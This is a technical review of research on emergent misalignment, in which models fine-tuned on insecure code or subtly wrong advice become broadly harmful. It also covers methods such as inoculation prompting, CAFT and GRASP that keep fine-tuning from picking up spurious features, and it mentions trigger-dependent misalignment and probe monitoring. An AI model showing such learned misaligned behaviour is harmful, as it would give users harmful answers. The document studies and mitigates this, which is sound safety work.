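*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the training data has a large effect on which questions produce harmful answers. If fine-tuning raised the probability of a persona equally for every prompt, this effect should be small. Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code or bad advice and tested them on 822 real chatbot prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the training prompts. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful when this distance was smaller, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

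The correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported only the best layer for each model. Many other layers showed the same trend, though. The result seems to conflict with the finding of Awasthi and colleagues that distance between inputs does not predict spillover, but Li and colleagues measured a different distance, the one between the model's internal activations. For a final linear layer, the gradient with respect to the weights is the activation vector, so prompts with similar activations also have similar gradients.

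Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. This reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average, and the advice format produced more misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the activation directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. These results are evidence against a single evil persona that every harmful dataset brings out, but they do not rule out several personas, or one whose probability depends on the prompt.

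The format effect may come from the prompt's task rather than its subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They trained a model on harmful answers from one combination at a time and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks in the same subject. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both tell the user what to do.

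The choice of test questions also affects the measured rate of misalignment. A model has plenty of room to give a harmful answer that still makes sense when asked an open-ended question about a risky investment, but very little when asked to summarise a passage of mathematics. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for such an answer, without seeing any answers, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. A test made up mostly of summarisation requests could therefore make a model seem safer than it is.

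They also trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, where each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item. They arbitrarily called one answer "aligned" and trained the model to prefer it everywhere. Fine-tuning the model on the other answer in one cell changed its preference in other cells, especially those with the same task. The data had no malicious human authors, so this kind of spread does not require a persona in the ordinary sense. The result could mean either that fine-tuning reversed a general preference or that it partly undid the earlier alignment training.

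Zhang and colleagues asked how much of the pattern was present before fine-tuning. A question's score in the original pretrained model correlated at only about 0.30 with its score after fine-tuning on bad data, which would explain about 9% of the variation. On the 320 questions about harm, typical scores before and after fine-tuning also differed in every model they tested. The match should be closer if fine-tuning merely returned a model to its pretrained behaviour. The original model's activations on a question predicted more of the variation in alignment scores, between 20% and 50%.

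They also measured how much of a test question's activations lay within the main directions of the training prompts. The more overlap a question had, the more closely its changes matched those of the training prompts. In a middle layer, overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in this match, compared with 3% for random directions. In the final layer, it accounted for only 26%. This supports the geometric account, although the measure uses activations instead of the gradients in the theorem, and the results come from a single family of models.

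Hunter and colleagues tested the persona account more broadly, with 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking and cooperation. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured the side effects on all the others. If training simply selected a character with a fixed set of traits, the side effects should be similar however they strengthened the trait. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning correlated at 0.71 across models, but correlated at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning. Predictions based on how traits go together in people correlated with the measured side effects at about 0.32. For instance, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest.

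This is evidence against a strong version of the persona account, but it may support the idea that curation is a confounder. The supervised models learned from written examples, which can carry incidental traits along with the intended one, while the reinforcement-learning models received only scores for their own answers. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once and used only 50 examples for supervised training, so some of the difference may also be noise.

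The pretrained model can even determine the direction of the effect. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some versions became more likely to choose misaligned answers, while others became slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly during pretraining. The curator's intent was the same each time, so the difference must come from what each version had learned, perhaps because the representations that support this kind of generalisation broke down and later recovered.

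## Ways to make fine-tuning learn the intended feature

A developer who has labelled examples of Spanish prose and English code can train on them. If she only suspects that language is a problem, she can tell the model to ignore it. If she suspects nothing, she has to rely on assumptions about how spurious features usually behave, and the less she knows, the stronger these assumptions have to be.

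### Counterexamples and group labels

The most direct fix is to add passages from the missing cells to the training set, either found or written for the purpose, and label them by the target feature. In the feature-strength study, adding examples from one missing cell was often enough, but it barely changed the result when the spurious feature altered the whole text, as leetspeak does. A developer therefore needs examples from both missing cells, or should at least test the model on the cell she leaves out.

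Counterexamples are usually scarce, so developers often give them extra weight. Group reweighting sorts the training examples into groups by label and spurious feature, then gives every group the same total weight. In the earlier calculation with two features, 10% of the examples were counterexamples, and the model needed about 100 steps to classify them correctly. If each counterexample counts five times and each ordinary example 0.56 times, the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label. The counterexamples and ordinary examples then cancel each other's effect on the spurious feature's weight, which stays at zero, and the model classifies the counterexamples correctly from the first step.

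Reweighting training examples cannot help when the data has no examples of a particular combination of label and spurious feature. It also helps little when the model can memorise the counterexamples to the spurious correlation, as Sagawa and colleagues found with the largest networks they trained.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), from 2019, concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss:

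min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with weights θ. Suppose one model gets 3% of ordinary examples and 40% of counterexamples wrong, while another gets 8% and 12% wrong. If a tenth of the data are counterexamples, the average errors are 6.7% and 8.4%. Ordinary training favours the first model and worst-group training the second. Memorisation is a problem here too, because a model that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group.

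Both methods require the value of the spurious feature for every training example. Just Train Twice, from 2021, avoids this by training a first model, treating its mistakes as likely counterexamples, and giving them more weight in a second round of training. This works only if the data contain counterexamples.

Last-layer retraining can work with a small amount of labelled data. The developer fine-tunes as usual, freezes everything except the final layer and retrains that layer on data in which the spurious feature does not predict the label. For BERT-base with three labels, retraining adjusts only about 2,300 parameters. The method fails if the frozen layers represent the target feature poorly, but they represented it well in the bird experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues.

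These methods usually deal with spurious features that the developer already knows or can find in her data. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested whether training on many known cases also protects a model against new ones. They started from 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that seemed to come from a spurious cue, such as taking an umbrella as a sign of rain in a sunny picture. For each of these, an image generator produced ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more. They then fine-tuned two open-weight models on some of the cases and tested them on the original images from the others:

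| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, new spurious cues | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, new spurious cues | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| **Ordinary questions** | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| **Original images with spurious cues** | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| **Generated images with spurious cues** | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
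| **Generated images and ordinary questions** | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the generated images roughly doubled the models' accuracy on cues that were absent from the training data, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to consider the whole scene, and that part of their usual accuracy comes from shortcuts. Another explanation is that the models learned a new shortcut, which is to reject the obvious answer. They could learn this because the answer suggested by the most obvious cue is always wrong in these training images. The rule would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training data makes the rule less useful, and doing so recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Results on the generated images without the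 cue would help distinguish the two explanations, but the fine-tuning comparison does not include them. Each test also used only about 25 original images, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

### Describing the feature in words

A developer without counterexamples may still be able to describe the feature she wants. The feature-strength study tested such descriptions on all 663 pairs of features, naming each feature in turn in the prompt. One prompt was an instruction to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore every other property. Both features still fitted every label. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, the description moved the fine-tuned model towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, usually even when the model had favoured the other feature. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it worked for difficult features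 such as lying. Naming a few of the strongest features, including leetspeak, moved the model away from them, since they had little room to gain.

Gradient starvation may explain why describing the intended feature in the prompt helps. If the prompt already makes the model use that feature to answer, fine-tuning has less error left to reduce by learning the spurious one. The study did not test this explanation.

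The descriptions had little effect on probes. The researcher put the same instruction before the passage so that it could influence the model's activations on the passage, but those activations barely changed. Naming a feature changed the model's answer much more than its representation of the text. A developer who monitors a model with probes therefore cannot expect to steer the probes by naming a feature.

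A warning can help even if it does not name the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues asked models to list possible spurious features in an image and then answer without relying on them, with no fine-tuning. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images with spurious cues rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and the two open-weight models gained about 14 points, reaching 50.0% and 51.6%. Guessing would score 40.7%, so they conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to be a general solution. However, prompting lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by at most two points, much less than fine-tuning on spurious cases did.

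In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples that mostly came with an instruction to focus on one feature or ignore another, and the right answer depended on the instruction. For one dataset, they had a language model insert the words "Pineapple" and "Bayesian" into film reviews, and they paired "Pineapple" with the negative label. The right label for an enthusiastic review containing "Pineapple" is positive if the instruction is to focus on sentiment, and negative if the instruction is to focus on the keyword.

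They also made a version of MNLI with the text's genre as the spurious feature. The fine-tuned models scored over 80% on genres absent from training when instructed to judge the inference or ignore the genre. They also trained models on six kinds of bias from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and accuracy was similar on three other kinds. Rewording the instructions made little difference, and ratings of the models' answers to general requests did not change significantly.

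The method requires a developer to annotate the spurious feature in every training example and decide which answer goes with it. In the experiments on reviews and genres, Lamb and colleagues also balanced the training sets so that the spurious feature did not predict the true label, and introduced the correlation only in the tests. The models learned to obey instructions about features, but it remains unclear whether such an instruction could break an exact tie like the one between Spanish and code, which is the hardest case.

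### Requesting or removing the unwanted feature

Tan et al. and Wichers et al. developed inoculation prompting, in which the developer requests the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and omits the request when the model is in use. In the earlier example, a malicious persona with a probability of 0.1% added 6.9 nats to the loss. If a request for malice raises the probability to 90% before training, the persona adds only 0.1 nats, so the model has little left to learn.

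The control in which users requested insecure code for teaching produced no misalignment, and it is close to a direct test of the method. The method works only if the developer knows which behaviour to request and the model can already produce it on request. The behaviour may also return if a later prompt resembles the training request, as it did in the models that were misaligned only when a trigger was present.

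Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the model's activations. The developer finds a direction v, of length 1, that corresponds to the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, she removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training can no longer lower the loss through that direction. Casademunt and colleagues looked for directions using sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. With either method, someone has to recognise which directions represent the unwanted concept.

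Gilligan-Lee and colleagues list published results for CAFT on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and it wrote vulnerable code in 93.9% of test tasks, as it was trained to do. CAFT reduced misalignment to 0.5% with PCA and 2.4% with sparse autoencoders, but the rate of vulnerable code also fell, to 84.8% and 87.3% respectively. Some loss is expected if the removed direction also carries information needed for the task.

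### Assumptions about causal structure

Causal fine-tuning, the method of Yu and colleagues, needs neither labels for the spurious feature nor a description of it. It relies on the stable component that they assume the pretrained and fine-tuned representations share. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model while fine-tuning another, so that each text has two representations.
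2. Train a small module to extract the same variable C from both. This is the supposedly stable component.
3. Compute surface features Φ from the word embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents each word.
4. Train a classifier on C and Φ. For each prediction, combine the text's own C with surface features drawn at random from texts in the same batch, and average over 20 draws.

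The last step approximates the effect of an intervention:

p(y | do(x)) ≈ (1/20) Σₖ p(y | C, Φₖ)

For a review that mentions Amazon, the model bases its prediction on the review's own stable component and a mixture of surface features from Amazon and Yelp reviews, so the source should have less influence.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on reviews in which the name of the site matched the sentiment 90% of the time, then varied this share in the tests. They also tried weight averaging, which averages the model's weights from several points in training and makes no causal assumptions. The table gives F1 scores, which are close to accuracy here because the two classes are balanced:

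| | Site matches sentiment in 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary fine-tuning** | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| **Weight averaging** | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
| **Causal fine-tuning** | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |

These scores imply that when the site name is misleading, the model gets about 31% of reviews right after ordinary fine-tuning, 42% with weight averaging and 44% after causal fine-tuning. Causal fine-tuning makes the model rely less on the site name, but the model still gets most of these reviews wrong.

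When the planted signal was in words such as "and" and "the", weight averaging did better than causal fine-tuning. With 10% agreement on Amazon reviews, weight averaging scored 59.8 and causal fine-tuning scored 56.4. Causal fine-tuning scored higher when the researchers made the signal four or eight times as strong, but by no more than 1.3 points. Causal fine-tuning also needs its two representations to differ. When Yu and colleagues used the fine-tuned representation for both, the score for misleading site names fell from 49.2 to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

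Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, assume more narrowly that the answer to a reasoning problem depends on its logical structure and not on the events it mentions. They use GPT-4o-mini to replace each event with a placeholder, then assign random capital letters to the placeholders, so "Husbands set the alarm" might become "K = 1". They train the model on the converted problems and convert new problems the same way.

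They tested the method with Qwen2.5-3B on PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions. One test used ordinary statements, another swapped the events so that the statements conflicted with common sense, and a third replaced them with random strings such as "xvua". When the models gave only a yes or no answer, their accuracies were:

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary statements | Against common sense | Random strings |
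|---|---|---|---|
| **100 original problems** | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| **100 converted problems** | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| **90% of the data, original** | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| **90% of the data, converted** | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

Training on the converted data improved accuracy on statements that contradict common sense, which adding more of the original data did not do. Gui and Ji describe the drop in accuracy on ordinary statements as within 3%, but with 100 examples it was nearly 11 points. On CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect, conversion mainly reduced the number of examples the model needed. With written reasoning and 100 examples, it raised accuracy on the problems that contradict common sense from 68.9% to 78.0%. With 90% of the data, training on the original problems gave slightly higher accuracy than training on the converted ones (95.7% compared with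 94.6%).

The conversion depends on GPT-4o-mini finding every event, and it would remove necessary information from tasks where the content matters. If letters replaced the events in a film review, for example, it might be impossible to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. The developer also has to know that names and events are irrelevant, which amounts to a broad description of the spurious feature.

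### The three stages of GRASP

GRASP, short for "gradient projection of associated spurious patterns", comes closest to working without such knowledge. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed it for an attribute that the curation of a dataset has put into every example, such as a persona. It has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA as usual and save the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each ΔW, which breaks it into simple patterns in order of size. Each pattern has an input direction v and an output direction u. Keep only the largest pattern.
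3. Return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it again on the same data. At every step, remove the part of each gradient g that would rebuild the saved pattern.

The formula for the third stage is

g ← g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

Suppose u and v are both (1, 0), and the gradient g has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2). Then uᵀgv is 5, and the new gradient has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2). This is the smallest change to the gradient that keeps uᵀWv constant.

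The projection preserves the pretrained model's component along the pattern, so if uᵀWv is 3 before fine-tuning, it stays at 3. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a developer should remove the new correlation between persona and task but keep the model's ability to represent the persona, because that ability may be useful for the task. CAFT instead removes the concept from the activations.

The projection is exact for plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient and carries over part of earlier gradients, so some of the pattern can return. In the medical experiment, the saved pattern accounted for 0.72 of the length of the weight change after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 after GRASP, averaged over 196 matrices.

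### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem concerns how well the largest pattern matches the spurious attribute. It assumes that the gradient from each training example is a sum of three parts:

gᵢ = αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ + μ + ξᵢ

The first part is the spurious attribute, which has the same directions u_S and v_S in every example and an average strength of ᾱ. The second, μ, is the average task gradient, whose total strength ‖μ‖ is spread about evenly over r directions. The third is noise. If u₁ and v₁ are the directions that GRASP finds, their alignment with the true ones satisfies

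|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − sampling noise

and the noise term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

Suppose the task has 0.2 times the strength of the spurious attribute and covers 25 directions. With ᾱ set to 1, the task's strength in any single direction is at most 0.2/√25 = 0.04. Without the noise, the proof goes as follows:

1. Along the true spurious directions, the average gradient has a strength of at least 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.
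2. The largest pattern must be at least as strong as that.
3. The strength of the largest pattern is also at most its alignment with the spurious attribute plus 0.04.
4. The alignment is therefore at least 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

Other values give weaker or stronger guarantees:

| Task strength relative to the spurious attribute | Task covers 1 direction | 25 directions | 100 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
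| **0.2** | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| **1** | no guarantee | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| **2.5** | no guarantee | no guarantee | 0.50 |

The second theorem states that the projection removes most of the spurious gradient and little of the task gradient. With 25 task directions, it removes at most 1/√25, or 20%, of the average task gradient. With an alignment of 0.92, it removes 0.92², or about 85%, of the gradient along the true spurious directions. The remaining spurious gradient, including the part that now points in other directions, has a length of √(1 − 0.92²), or 39% of the original.

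The proof also treats ΔW as a simple sum of gradients, which only approximates a full LoRA run. In two of the three experiments, LoRA limited each update to rank 16, so no update could represent a task with 25 separate directions.

### Insecure code, medical advice and political drift

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on the 32-billion-parameter coding model and a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. For the medical task, they trained the chat model on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong advice. It succeeded if it still gave such advice on medical questions without becoming misaligned elsewhere. For the political task, they trained it on 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, 70% of which leaned right.

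| Task and measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insecure code:** misaligned answers to general questions | not reported | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| **Insecure code:** vulnerable code on test tasks | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| **Medical advice:** misaligned answers to general questions | not reported | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| **Medical advice:** match with the training style, 0 to 5 | not reported | 2.28 | 2.28 |
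| **Finance:** lean on other political topics, 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| **Finance:** substance of financial answers, 0 to 5 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The result on insecure code is the strongest. When the researchers projected out a direction they had found from labelled answers, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. With GRASP, it stayed at zero after both two and three passes. The researchers collected 800 answers, and even if all of them were coherent, finding no misaligned ones is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

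The comparison of task performance is less even, because GRASP had three passes and the ordinary model had about two. GRASP reached 92.3% by the end, but after two passes it was at 86.2%, in the same range as CAFT.

In the medical task, the drop from 2.7% to 0.5% means that misaligned answers fell from about 22 to about 4 out of 800. Removing GRASP's direction from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned but matched the training style better, with a score of 2.85. Removing it only when the model was in use reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the model refused 65 of the 800 questions and its style score fell to 1.18. The best method therefore depends on the developer's priorities.

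GRASP more than halved the political drift. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues stress that it also improved the financial answers, but this improvement was only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The untouched model scored 1.69 for substance, so a developer who wanted better financial advice would have done best not to train on this data.

### When the surprising part is the new skill

GRASP depends on the assumption that the spurious part of the data is the part least likely under the pretrained model. This is plausible for a malicious persona, which safety training has suppressed, but doubtful when a developer wants to teach the model something new.

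Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to write every answer in a private notation that was not in the pretraining data. The example answers also happen to be curt. The model knows how to be curt but not how to use the notation. Suppose the average gradient has a strength of 3 along one pattern for the notation and 1 along an unrelated pattern for curtness. GRASP would remove the notation pattern because it is the largest, and the second round of training would teach the model to be curt while making the notation harder to learn.

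Fine-tuning is less likely to learn a spurious feature in place of the intended skill when the skill has many separate parts, because no single pattern covers much of it. The risk is greatest for skills that require the same change in every answer, such as a new output format.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend checking that the largest singular value is well above the second. The ratio between them averaged 2.3 in the medical task and 2.8 in the political one. It would be 3 in the private notation example, so the check would pass even though the method would remove the wrong thing. They don't report the ratio for any dataset without a spurious attribute, so it is unclear how often an ordinary task produces a similar gap.

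They argue that an empty guarantee is useful when the assumptions fail, because the theorem then doesn't imply that the algorithm has found a spurious factor. But the algorithm still removes the largest pattern, so they also suggest inspecting that pattern and using knowledge of the subject to decide whether to remove it. This is sensible, but someone still has to recognise the spurious attribute.

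The effect on a sample of Spanish code and English prose is hard to predict. The pretrained model already represents both features, so neither should be very surprising. The projection might make the second round of training more likely to use code if the first round learned to use language, but it could also push the model towards language if the first round had correctly learned to use code.

### Required knowledge and possible checks

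Each method can fail in its own way, so a developer needs a check suited to the method as well as a general test:

| Method | What the developer must know | Check for failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterexamples, reweighting, worst-group training** | Which examples break the correlation, or how to find them | Measure the error on every cell, with examples kept out of training |
| **Last-layer retraining** | A small set in which the features vary separately | Repeat the test on data from another source |
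| **Naming the feature, focus instructions** | A description of the intended or unwanted feature; for focus training, also annotations | Reword the instruction, then leave it out |
| **Inoculation prompting** | The unwanted behaviour | Test ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training request |
| **CAFT** | A direction for the unwanted concept | Train for longer and see whether the behaviour returns |
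| **Causal fine-tuning** | That the two representations share a stable component | Reverse a suspected correlation and compare with weight averaging |
| **Causality-aware post-training** | Which content is irrelevant to the answer | Swap the names and events |
| **GRASP** | That the spurious attribute is uniform and more surprising than the task | Add only the largest pattern to the pretrained model and see what changes |

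The check for GRASP takes little work because the pattern is available after the second stage. The developer can add the pattern to the pretrained model and see what changes. Removing it makes sense if it produces the unwanted persona, but the developer should keep it if it mainly improves performance on the task.

The number of examples in each missing cell affects how precisely the general test can measure the error rate. If a classifier makes no errors on 300 passages of Spanish prose, its true error rate on such passages is probably below 1%. With 30 passages, the upper limit is about 10%. The developer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because the same data can produce models that use different features.

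She needs two models for comparison, the pretrained model and an ordinarily fine-tuned model stopped at the same task performance. Comparison with the pretrained model would have shown the loss of substance in the financial answers. Without the second comparison, a method could appear to work only because the model learned less from the data, as happened with many of the settings that Mukherjee and colleagues tried.

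If she does not know which spurious feature to look for, she can compare the pretrained and fine-tuned models on a broad set of unrelated prompts and read the answers that changed most. This could reveal a political slant or a persona, but it would reveal that a code classifier depends on Spanish only if some of the prompts contained Spanish prose or English code.
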